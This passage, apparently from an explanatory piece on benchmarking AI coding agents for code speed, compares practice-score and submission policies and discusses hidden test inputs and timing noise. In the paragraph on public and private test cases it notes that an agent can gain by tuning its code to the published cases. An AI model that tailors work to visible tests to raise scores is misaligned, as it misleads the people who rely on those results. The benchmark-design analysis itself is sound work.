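| Compared with | Kernels | Speed without practice scores | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited practice scores and submissions | Short loops | 0.88× (0.81–0.97) | −6.2 points |
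| Unlimited practice scores, one submission | Short loops | 0.86× (0.78–0.95) | −5.6 points |
| Unlimited practice scores, one submission | Scientific codes | 0.81× (0.69–0.94) | −8.3 points |

Agents without practice scores wrote slower code in all three comparisons. The 0.88× comes from only two models, at 0.83× and 0.94×, and the 0.94× on its own could be chance. The agents also used fewer tokens, so some of the slowdown may come from stopping sooner. Allowing more than one final submission made no measurable difference to speed. The researchers therefore recommend unlimited practice scores and a single submission. This seems a good compromise because it keeps the feedback that agents use and gives them only one chance at the final inputs.

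Hidden workloads also make the goal less clear. In the kernel where each number depends on the one K places earlier, the best program for K = 1 is quite different from the best one for a large K. An engineer would normally know which case matters. An agent that doesn't know has to handle them all, so the benchmark rewards versatile code over code that is fastest for one case.

Benchmark designers can show agents what kinds of input to expect without revealing every test case. For each operation, Gao and colleagues build 100 test cases by the same rules for size, shape and range of values. They publish 20 and plan to keep the other 80 on the leaderboard's server. All 100 count towards the score, so an agent can still gain a little by tuning its code to the public cases.

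Fresh inputs also add noise. In the earlier example of finding three numbers that add up to zero, the better algorithm was 16× as fast on a list of 100 numbers and 166× as fast on a list of 1,000. If two agents submitted that program and the grader drew a short list for one and a long list for the other, their scores would differ about tenfold. Timing the base code on the same list doesn't help, because the speedup depends on the list's length. Averaging over many draws reduces the difference. A simpler solution is to fix the sizes and vary only the contents, or to grade every agent on the same secret inputs and replace them before the next round.
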